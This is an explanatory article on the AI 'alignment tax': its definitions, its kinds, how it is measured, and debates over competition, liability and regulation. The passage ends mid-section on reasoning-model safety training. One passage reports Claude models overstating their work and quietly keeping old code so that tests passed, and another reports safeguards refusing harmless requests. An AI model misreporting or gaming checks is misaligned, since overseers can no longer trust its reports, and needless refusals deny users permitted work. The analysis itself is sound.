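# The alignment tax: what it means, how it is estimated, and whether it pushes developers to cut safety work

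## What the alignment tax is

The alignment tax is the extra money, staff time, computing power or delay involved in aligning an AI system, which means making it reliably do what its developers and users intend, within limits that protect other people. It also includes any ability the system loses as a result, such as skill at translation or programming. The tax is measured against an otherwise equal system built without alignment work. Some researchers call it the "safety tax". Most of the discussion concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

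### How developers train a language model

Developers first pre-train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. They feed it enormous quantities of text and tune those numbers until it predicts well what comes next. This stage takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well produce five more, because a web page with one question often lists others.

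Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about forty contractors to write examples of good answers, and the researchers trained their base model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request from best to worst, and the researchers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the reward model scored new answers, and the researchers trained the language model to produce answers with high scores. The ranking and scoring steps are the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the procedure is needed because predicting the next word of a web page is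 a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Answering requests with a trained model takes computing power, which engineers call inference compute to distinguish it from the computing power used in training. Some safeguards add to inference compute because they run separately from the model. For example, a company may filter everything users send and everything the model produces, and it then pays for that filter on each request for as long as the product is on sale.

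### Where the term comes from

The idea of an alignment tax is older than today's chatbots. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, compared two imaginary projects to build an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Both have the same ideas and similar computing power, but one cuts every corner while the other hurries only as far as it can while keeping a better than one-in-four chance of success. Yudkowsky argued that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less, because it has more code to write, testing takes longer, and the team has to pass up some of the fastest solutions. He based the 50% figure on analogies with rockets, hospital equipment and secure operating systems, since there was nothing to measure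 in 2017.

Paul Christiano, whom TIME describes as one of the principal architects of RLHF, named the alignment tax. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a talk he gave in August 2019, in which he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. He said that someone who wants an AI that robustly tries to do what they want may have to settle for a less competent one, and he defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), the published version of the talk, introduced the distinction between paying the tax and reducing it, which later writers still use.

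To pay the alignment tax, companies and governments must be willing to bear the cost of aligning a system and to hold it back until it is aligned. Getting them to do so may take persuasion or an agreement among rivals. Researchers can reduce the tax by working on kinds of AI that are easier to align, or by looking for ways to align the kinds people already build without making them worse. For instance, if a system whose beliefs people can read is easier to align than an opaque network, anyone who makes readable systems work better lowers the tax, even without working on opaque ones.

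The alignment tax falls between two limiting cases. If the tax is zero, the aligned system is as good and as cheap as the unaligned one, and nobody has a reason to release the unaligned one. At the other limit, alignment destroys everything that made the system useful, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no system at all. The 2022 essay *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* equates an infinite tax with an unsolvable problem. It also argues that developers learn the real size of the tax only in retrospect, and perhaps not even then. For example, a precaution against a failure with a 1% chance of happening will look like wasted money 99 times out of 100.

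In research on language models, the term took on a narrower meaning. Wiktionary's earliest example is a paper from the AI company Anthropic, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Askell, Bai and colleagues took up the worry that aligned models might be weaker than "raw or unaligned models". They ran the same tests with and without fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant placed before each request, and found that their large models lost little performance. Yudkowsky had used the term to mean years of work on a system that nobody had built, whereas Askell and colleagues meant points on a programming test. Ouyang and colleagues used it in the same narrow way three months later, and much technical work has done so since, presumably because a test score is much easier to get than the length of a hypothetical project.

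### The kinds of cost

Jan Leike, who co-led the team behind InstructGPT, went back to the wide meaning in his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He counts any additional cost of aligning a system as an alignment tax, and he separates performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes.

An aligned model has a performance tax on a capability if it scores lower on that capability than the unaligned model does. For example, an assistant might translate French less accurately after alignment training. Because the definition applies to each capability separately, the same training can make a model worse at translation and better at summarising.

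The development tax covers researchers' time, computing power and other spending on alignment before release. The pay of OpenAI's forty contractors belongs here.

The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time that alignment work adds before a model's release. If a company's base model is ready in January and alignment training and human evaluation last until April, the company loses three months of potential sales.

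A developer can often reduce one part of the tax by increasing another, for example by hiring more contractors to finish sooner. The tax also includes some inconvenience. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of adding alignment material to the pre-training text, measures the tax by how complicated a technique is to implement as well as by lost capability, on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits into their existing training process.

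Development and time-to-deployment taxes end, by definition, when the product goes on sale. Much of the work continues after that, and much of it starts again with the next model; this recurring part is the running cost.

One component of the alignment tax is the work of finding out which values a model's behaviour shows. Askell and colleagues wrote about two hundred test items by hand, roughly fifty each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and the rest for other behaviour. Each item pairs a better reply with a worse one, and the score is how often the model favours the better reply. Such tests become less useful as models improve. The same team asked contractors to compare models in conversation, and the ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) but barely moved between 13 and 52 billion. The team did not believe that the two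 largest models were equally good, and attributed the result to the contractors' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly. If they are right, evaluating a stronger model takes better trained people, who presumably cost more.

Another component is ethical review, the work of deciding whether to release a product, to whom, and with which restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic made this decision twice for one underlying model. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that pass requests on certain topics to a weaker model, and offered Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

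Safety work also includes adaptation, because the model, its uses and the attacks on it all change. With Fable 5, this began early. Anthropic had set the safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model quickly. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they caught some harmless requests. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), the company said it was already working on improvements. By September it had retuned the safeguards and expected 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In the meantime, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that the interventions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. So a single safeguard can produce a performance tax through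 over-refusals (refusals of legitimate requests), and then a running cost as engineers work to reduce them.

### Why the baseline decides the answer

The alignment tax is measured against a baseline, the unaligned system in the comparison. Authors choose different baselines, often without saying so.

Suppose a company's finished assistant completes 76 out of 100 customer tasks. Suppose also that the base model completes 40, the same assistant without safeguards completes 80, and a rival's product completes 79. The finished assistant completes 36 more tasks than the base model, which researchers call a negative tax. The tax is 4 tasks when measured against the assistant without safeguards, and 3 when measured against the rival's product.

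Researchers use all of these comparisons. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the raw text predictor as its baseline and defines the tax as the pre-trained model's score on a general test suite minus the same model's score after safety training. This method attributes every effect of post-training, good or bad, to alignment, and the result depends heavily on the test. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Yet their contractors preferred its answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time, so the tax against the same baseline was positive on those benchmarks and negative by contractor preference.

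Other authors measure the tax against a model that is already useful. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) studies reasoning models, which work through a problem in explicit steps before answering, and defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares the finished assistant with a copy from which the researchers have removed the tendency to refuse. Both designs come closer to measuring the performance lost to safety alone, because both models in each comparison have the helpfulness that post-training adds.

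Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 shows only part of the alignment tax. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Mythos 5 has itself had alignment training, although Anthropic did not design it to be safe for general use. The difference between the two products therefore reflects the added safeguards but not the alignment training.

Customers instead compare a model with the other products they could buy. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious restrictions, some of which interfered with legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and attracted more users. Leike concedes that this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways. Comparison with a rival may matter most for sales, and Leike's argument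 about markets depends on it, but it doesn't separate the effect of alignment from the other differences between two companies.

The level of safety must also be held constant, since otherwise a developer could report a low tax by doing little safety work. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) defines an "alignment burden" as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated reference state to a safety target, which consists of a particular test and a tolerated rate of violations. If the resource is lost capability, the burden is the alignment tax at a fixed level of safety. Few of the figures in circulation come with all of these details.

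### Where the word misleads

The "tax" in "alignment tax" is a metaphor, since no government collects it. When a developer pays contractors to rank answers, the money goes to the contractors, and when alignment training makes a model worse at translation, nobody receives anything. The tax also has no set rate, and a developer can skip the alignment work unless the law requires it.

Some of the spending also buys things that customers want. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, according to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The training that made it better at following instructions also made its answers more truthful, so it is hard to see how to divide the contractors' pay between product development and tax. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* argues that safety is to some degree a capability, since a wholly unsafe system is useless.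 It compares AI to cars, which were at first so dangerous that making them safer was a large part of making them useful. Safety features started to make the ride worse only later. The essay also concedes to sceptics that if RLHF provides no safety worth mentioning, or none that would survive in much more capable systems, then its cost is not an alignment tax.

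## The main views on what the cost does to developers

If part of the alignment tax buys something customers want, developers will pay that part without persuasion. People disagree about how large the rest of the tax is and how companies respond to it. Some think the cost pushes developers to cut alignment work, and others think the work earns its cost back. Others argue that the market can't solve the problem, because careless developers mostly harm people who neither buy nor sell AI. Some critics think the cost is exaggerated, or that large companies use it to win rules that hurt small ones. Many people hold more than one of these views. Jan Leike, for example, made the fullest case that the cost leads to cuts, but he also gave good evidence that some alignment work earns its cost back.

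### Competition pushes developers to cut

Leike set out his argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* in late 2022. Suppose several companies sell language models, and their pre-trained models are about equally good. One company does more alignment work than the rest, and its model gets worse at something, such as writing code. Customers who care mainly about code then have a reason to switch to a rival whose model lost less of that ability. The company that did more alignment work loses market share, and its alignment methods spread more slowly as a result.

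How much worse would the model have to be? Leike turns lost capability into money by asking how much extra inference compute the aligned model needs to catch up. A model can often do better on a hard task by producing several answers and keeping the best. If the aligned model always needs two answers to match the unaligned model's one, it costs twice as much to run, and the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%. (The essay gives 40%, which counts the first of the four answers as an extra.)

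Leike thinks that even a 10% tax might be too much in a competitive market, because a company that charges 10% more than its rivals could lose a lot of customers in the long run. Switching is especially easy for customers who use a model through an API, which lets their own software send requests to it. Some companies sell a service that routes requests between models, including the one whose founder complained about Fable 5's safeguards.

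His market example is DALL·E 2, whose less restricted competitors won more users. The example fits his argument but is weak evidence for it because, as he notes, the products also differed in other ways. For example, people could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computers, which would probably have attracted users whatever its restrictions.

A company without rivals also has reasons to skimp on alignment. If alignment makes a model less capable, customers will pay less for it. High alignment costs make the project a worse investment. And if customers would already pay for the unaligned model, the company loses sales each day it spends on alignment. A monopolist can choose to accept these losses, but a company in a close race may fear that it won't survive them.

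Leike's argument that companies can't bear a large alignment tax assumes that nobody enforces alignment standards on all of them, a condition people often drop when they repeat the argument. If every company had to meet the same standards, none would lose customers to a less careful rival. The argument also covers only systems that companies sell. An AI that does alignment research inside a company doesn't have to compete for customers, so it can be very inefficient and still be worth running. If the research for a new model would ordinarily take computing power worth 1% of that model's development cost, a 1,000% tax raises the figure to 11%. Leike thinks a developer could bear that, as long as the performance tax doesn't grow much from one generation to the next.

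Later versions of the argument focus more on catastrophe than on lost customers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that market demand or the fear of costly regulation may give AI companies some profit motive for safety, but he argues that fierce competition may distort the calculation. He cites an earlier description of this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it would gain by not cooperating. They could agree to test each other's models or to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead worries that antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, may deter them even when the agreement would be legal.

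Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, now makes much the same argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial pressure can set off a "race to the bottom" and make AI more dangerous. He and his co-founders hoped Anthropic would start a race to the top by showing that a careful company could succeed commercially and by getting others to compete on safety. He hasn't given up on that, but he no longer thinks investment in safety is enough, and he wants companies to slow the improvement of their models. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, but the limits on speed in his plan depend on other companies accepting them too. He says a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that keeping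 control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

The amount of money at stake makes restraint harder. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Madison Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars and are under pressure to justify those valuations with better and better models. Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years, and the leading companies will have to earn a profit on that investment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that he doesn't believe anyone can scale AI safely. He wants the top companies to stop using their computing power to improve models.

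In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Nicholas Decker (2026) starts from similar premises and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that companies can reduce the risk by paying for more monitoring or by delaying when something looks dangerous, but that they need a lead over their rivals and some market power to do either. If the leaders paused alone, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take bigger risks. (Mechanize, a company in the industry, sponsored Decker's newsletter, though he says his views are independent of it.) If he is right, a government that helps smaller companies catch up with the leaders may get less safety as well as lower prices.

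### Alignment pays for itself

The opposing view is that alignment helps attract those same customers, because people who pay for an assistant want it to follow their instructions and not make things up. Leike accepts much of this in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Base models are awkward to use because they aren't trained to be helpful, so he estimates that the usability tax is well below zero for most uses. People preferred a small InstructGPT model to a base model more than a hundred times its size. He adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may carry their own tax.

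Supporters of this view sometimes call alignment work a "windfall" if it also improves the company's finances within a year or so. For example, a company might sell a tool for summarising medical studies to customers who stake their reputations on the summaries. The tool is worth buying only if it is accurate and customers can check how it reached its conclusions, so the company can't spend less on making it trustworthy without ruining the product. But companies profit only from the windfalls they know about. A start-up that plans a few months ahead is unlikely to find one that takes years of research, and a company that finds one has a reason to keep it secret. Supporters therefore want researchers to look for windfalls and publicise them.

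*Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, an early 2025 essay from the company AE Studio, compares alignment to solar power. For decades, people dismissed clean energy as an expensive luxury. Then the price of solar power fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and in many places people now choose it because it is cheaper than fossil fuel. The essay suggests that alignment could follow the same path, and gives RLHF as an example. Nearly all the leading companies use RLHF, or a version in which an AI gives the feedback, because they would fall behind without it, whether or not they care much about alignment. The essay also lists ten recent papers in which alignment-related techniques made models more capable. In one, researchers trained a model to criticise wrong solutions instead of imitating right ones, and it became better at mathematics after only about 50,000 examples.

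It is less clear that the comparison with solar power supports leaving alignment to the market. The essay notes that solar power became cheap through deliberate research and policy support, and it proposes grants, free computing power and preferential government contracts for companies that use the best alignment methods. Several of the ten papers are about getting more right answers, which any developer would want, and counting that as alignment makes a negative tax easy to find. One reader commented that AI companies might collect the subsidies by passing off capability work as safety work. The essay doesn't claim that every technique has a negative tax, and it says that methods like these are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems.

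Proponents of this view grew more confident as models improved. *Alignment will happen by default*, an essay from November 2025, holds that developers keep putting more training pressure on their models and that the models just get better at following developers' intentions. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition to release new models gave companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. One such tool is Petri, in which an AI model leads another through realistic situations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery, while a separate model scores the result. By this measure, models became much better aligned during 2025. Leike, who by then led alignment work at Anthropic, said the tool gave his team, for the first time, a number to improve.

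Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress but calls xAI, Elon Musk's company, "a different story altogether". His explanation for the progress, competition, can't account for this difference because xAI competed in the same market. Something else must, such as what the people in charge care about. Rinehart also says nobody can guarantee the trend will hold for much more capable models.

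In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the AI industry doesn't need to slow down, because market forces and competition will push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

Customers can't see all of a model's alignment, even if he is right about the part they can see. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It reports that the models often stopped early and overstated what they had done, and that on very hard tasks they quite commonly cheated without making this clear. Once, the author asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several jobs at the same time. The model wrote most of the new functions but left the program using the old ones,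 which it said it had kept for "backward compatibility". The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed.

Companies have a good reason to fix models that write programs that don't work, because paying customers will sooner or later notice. A Redwood Research author gives about a 70% chance that such behaviour will be much less of a problem within a year, but expects it to last longer on tasks where even experts often disagree about whether the work is good. For instance, an AI company might collect excellent training data for programming and satisfy its programming customers. Its models could still produce safety research that looks convincing but is wrong, and few customers would complain. The author concludes that commercial incentives "don't solve the problem but might help a bunch". This seems right to the extent that companies learn what to fix from complaints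 and test scores, because neither is much use when nobody can tell good work from bad.

### The harm falls on outsiders

A customer may also see a danger and have no reason to pay for protection against it. Suppose a laboratory buys access to a model that is good at biology. A safeguard that stops the model from helping someone make a dangerous virus is worth a great deal to the public, but the laboratory notices that the model sometimes refuses harmless requests. It may well prefer a rival's model without the safeguard, and that wouldn't mean it had misjudged the product. The risk to the public is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, so neither the seller nor the buyer has to count it.

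One possible answer is to let victims sue. If a developer expects to pay for the harm it causes, that harm is no longer an externality, so the developer has the right incentive to prevent it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, argued in September 2026 that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies.

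*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* explains why liability works badly for the largest harms. In its example, an AI company worth $800 billion causes an accident that does $5 trillion in damage. The owners can't lose more than the company is worth, and because much of that value is goodwill, the essay assumes that claims of $400 billion would bankrupt it. The owners lose nothing more from any damage beyond that.

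Suppose the accident has a 1% chance of happening and a $10 billion safeguard would prevent it. The public's expected loss is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. The owners' expected loss is only 1% of $400 billion, or $4 billion, so they do better to run the risk, even if every victim sues and wins. Unlike Leike's market argument, this one doesn't depend on competition, and a monopolist with perfectly satisfied customers would make the same choice. The argument leaves out that the people who run AI companies could also die in the worst accidents. That gives them a non-financial reason to prevent one, though a selfish executive would count only their own life.

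Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wants both liability and regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objects to treating this as an argument against regulation. He quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who replied to Sacks that someone would first have to pass new laws for AI or work out how existing laws apply to it.

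Dave Karpf argues more generally that regulation shapes what a market rewards. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom and thinks the current competition for customers and investment is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". For the same reason, he doesn't want the companies to police themselves. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) similarly argues that Trump is foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't be the ones to design it.

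### The cost is overstated, and large companies can exploit it

Some critics think the danger is smaller than the companies say, so much of the proposed safety spending would be wasted. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He also doubts that competition prevents the leading companies from slowing down. According to Constantin, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, since they are building the most advanced models. In his view, they don't need an antitrust exemption, which would let them "form a cartel", or a government approval process that replaces product liability.

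This is a fair challenge to anyone who says that a company would like to be careful but can't afford to. It works best against a company with a comfortable lead. Decker points out that if several companies are close together, one that slows down alone may only lose customers to the others. Sacks could reply that there are only a few leading companies, and that any of them could publicly stop first and invite the rest to follow.

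Other critics worry about who would have to follow the rules. In *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Jordan Mills reports the charge that the two companies are proposing rules partly to protect themselves from smaller rivals, and cites Aidan Gomez, who runs one such rival, Cohere. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti makes the related argument that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and put it in fewer hands.

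A fixed safety cost would burden small companies more than large ones. If a rule required every developer to spend $20 million on testing before releasing a model, it would add 0.2% to the cost of a $10 billion model and 40% to the cost of a $50 million one. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives some reason to think that real alignment costs follow this pattern. Leike says that most of the cost of aligning InstructGPT didn't depend on the model's size, and that a model ten times smaller would have taken a similar amount of effort. But he adds that in practice companies spend more on aligning larger models, because more is at stake. A government could exempt small developers, which would remove most of the burden but leave their models untested.

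Open-weight developers have a different problem, because they couldn't obey a rule that required them to filter every request, as a large company can do with its customers' requests. They publish the numbers that make up their models, so anyone can download and run them without the developer seeing the requests. Critics of safety rules see this as a loss for safety too. Akshay Krishnaswamy, the chief architect of the software company Palantir, told Madison Mills that open models are one way to scale AI safely.

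Many replies to these critics are about motives. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He also notes that the heads of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, thinks each of them sincerely believes the world would be better off if his own company won. These are good answers to the charge of conspiracy, but the sincerity of the people who proposed the rule doesn't reduce a small developer's $20 million bill.

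### Four questions that divide the views

The views differ on how large the alignment tax is, whether research can remove it, whether competition leads developers to cut safety work because of it, and who ultimately bears it.

| | Competition pushes developers to cut | Alignment pays for itself | The harm falls on outsiders | The cost is overstated or exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How large is the cost?** | Large enough to lose customers; 10% may be enough | Small, and often negative | More than developers gain from paying it, even if it is small | Small for useful safety work, large for complying with rules |
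| **Can research remove it?** | Research can lower it, but more capable models will need new methods | Mostly, given enough investment | Not where safeguards protect only strangers | Companies will find cheap methods themselves, and rules will add new costs |
| **Does competition turn it into cuts?** | Yes, and more so in a close race | No, it spreads methods that customers like | Yes, but a monopolist would also spend too little | No, market pressure and lawsuits discourage cuts |
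| **Who ends up paying?** | Careful developers, through lost sales | Hardly anyone, since customers get a better product | The public, unless the law makes developers pay | Small and open developers, and their customers |

A low alignment tax on a programming test would support AE Studio's view, but it would barely weaken the argument about outsiders. Developers who could protect the public for $1 million would still have no commercial reason to do it if no customer cared. The test also wouldn't measure the effect of the restrictions Leike had in mind with DALL·E 2, which affect what a model agrees to do rather than how well it does it.

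Evidence that developers cut safety work is harder to interpret, because two of the views predict such cuts. If competition causes them, as one view holds, a company should spend more on safety when it has a long lead and less when a rival catches up. The other view is that companies spend too little because outsiders bear the harm, which would be true whether or not a rival is close. An agreement among the leading companies could end a race between them, but it might not solve this second problem, because they might all agree on a level of safety that suits them and is too low for everyone else.

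Where a company gets the computing power for safety research also affects how much safety its spending buys. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If extra computing power for safety comes from customers, their service gets worse, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it comes from capability research, new capabilities arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for them but also makes customers wait for better models. Which source harms customers less depends on how much their service would improve once the company finished its most advanced models. If that improvement is large enough, delay harms customers so much that, in Gan's model, all the extra computing power comes from customers.

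## How much capability alignment costs a model

Most published figures for the alignment tax cover only lost capability. Researchers usually take a model's test score before alignment training and subtract its score afterwards, so a model that falls from 70% to 66% has a performance tax of 4 percentage points. If the score rises instead, some papers call the gain an alignment bonus.

### What the subtraction leaves out

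The measured alignment tax depends on how researchers combine test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses the overall score on a suite of tests, so a model that loses 6 points in maths and gains 6 in reading may show no tax. *SAVeR²* measures only reasoning and counts only losses, so its tax can't be negative. Averaging many loss-only figures will show a tax even if gains and losses are equally common.

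How much a lost point matters also depends on the starting score. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses gets about 25%. A fall from 45% to 35% therefore removes half of a model's advantage over guessing, while a fall from 95% to 85% removes a seventh of it.

A bigger problem is that tests cover few of the things customers do. When Ouyang and colleagues categorized requests sent to OpenAI's models, nearly 46% asked for a piece of writing and 11% for brainstorming, but under 3% asked a question about a supplied text. InstructGPT's worst losses included reading comprehension tests, which consist entirely of such questions, so a model can do much worse on a well-known test without many customers noticing. It can also get worse at writing stories without any test showing it.

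Accuracy scores also don't measure calibration, which is how well a model's expressed confidence matches how often it is right. Askell and colleagues write that a calibrated model should be correct 80% of the time when it gives 80% confidence. If two models each answer 80 out of 100 medical questions correctly, they get the same accuracy score. But if one presents every answer as certain and the other flags most of its 20 mistakes as doubtful, a doctor would much rather use the second.

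Alignment training may affect calibration. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that RLHF typically narrows the range of answers a model gives, and a model that nearly always gives the same answer may look more confident than it should. But InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it learned to hedge because they had told their contractors to reward humility.

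Too much caution can improve a model's score. Ouyang and colleagues tested an RLHF-trained GPT-3 on questions that invite common misconceptions, then repeated the test with an instruction to answer "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. The share of true answers rose from 76% to 94%, but the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 75% to 59%, so the model was declining questions it could have answered.

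### Converting lost points into computing power

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike instead counts the extra inference compute that the aligned model needs to recover the lost performance. A model that always needs two answers instead of one has a 100% tax. A model that needs four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the rest has a 30% tax, since it averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers per task.

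The number of attempts a model needs depends on its chance of success at each one. Suppose alignment lowers the chance that a model writes a working program from 60% to 40%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of two succeeds is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, so doubling the attempts, a tax of 100%, more than makes up the loss. If a company tests the first program and asks for another only when it fails, the model makes 1.6 attempts on average and the tax falls to 60%.

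These calculations hold only if someone can tell which answer is right. A programmer can check by running the program, but a law firm with two translations of a contract has to pay someone to choose between them. Extra attempts also don't help if the model fails the same tasks every time or keeps refusing them.

Converting the effect of alignment training into an equivalent amount of compute can also fail when the training makes a model more useful. Leike thinks most of OpenAI's customers would probably still have preferred InstructGPT to a base model of similar size, even if the base model had used a lot of extra inference compute. If so, no realistic amount of extra compute would have matched the training's value to them.

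### What the first experiments found

The early measurements are mostly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models tested. But people on both sides of the debate still cite them, and the differences between the results are informative.

In 2021, Askell and colleagues tested a minimal form of alignment that added sample conversations to the prompt without changing the models' parameters. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two tests that ask for short Python functions, the conversations made the smaller models significantly worse, apparently by confusing them, but noticeably improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

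On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, scores fell slightly, and the drop didn't depend much on the model's size. The layout of the test questions affected the scores far more than the sample conversations did. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive alignment methods might still reduce capability.

Ouyang and colleagues found an alignment tax when they trained InstructGPT. RLHF alone made the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, much worse at several tasks. Mixing some of the original pre-training text into the RLHF stage recovered most of the lost performance. The table gives scores out of 100 for prompts that included a few worked examples.

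| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The repair was less complete when the prompt had no worked examples. On DROP, the final model scored 15.2 against GPT-3's 27.5, a loss of nearly half. So even for one model and one test, the tax may be 2 points or 12, depending on whether the prompt includes worked examples.

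Raters still preferred answers from even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter base model, GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

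A month after that paper, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that RLHF barely reduced the capabilities of large models. On average across seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language, their small models scored much lower after RLHF, a loss they called a "severe" tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than their base versions when the prompt had no worked examples, and equally well when it had some. RLHF also improved the programming of models that had already received extra training on code, although the feedback was not about code.

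The gain over the base model disappeared once the base model's prompt showed what a good answer looked like. This suggests that RLHF taught the models to work out what a question was asking for, which is also how Bai and colleagues explain the programming result. That skill isn't new knowledge, but it is valuable to customers, who rarely write worked examples.

The choice of tests partly explains why OpenAI found an alignment tax and Anthropic found a bonus. Anthropic's seven tests included neither translation nor the two reading tests on which InstructGPT lost most. Both companies used HellaSwag, and both of their finished models improved on it. More safety training can't explain OpenAI's tax, because OpenAI trained InstructGPT mainly to be helpful, while Anthropic trained its models to be harmless as well.

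Anthropic's training conversations may also have suited its larger models better. Bai and colleagues point out that they collected feedback on answers from models with 52 billion parameters. The training text therefore resembled the output of the largest models more than that of the small models that did badly.

### Safety training for reasoning models

By 2025, the most capable models were reasoning models. Developers usually make these by training an ordinary assistant to write out long chains of reasoning, and then train the resulting model to be safe. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version of this process on three open 32-billion-parameter models. All three came from the same Qwen assistant but had received different reasoning training.

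The researchers trained each model for five passes over 1,000 safety examples, and compared two sets of examples. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. SafeChain contains longer chains of reasoning about harmful questions. They measured reasoning with problems from a mathematics competition (AIME24), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500) and PhD-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA). To measure safety, they asked the models 1,000 new harmful questions and had another model judge the answers.

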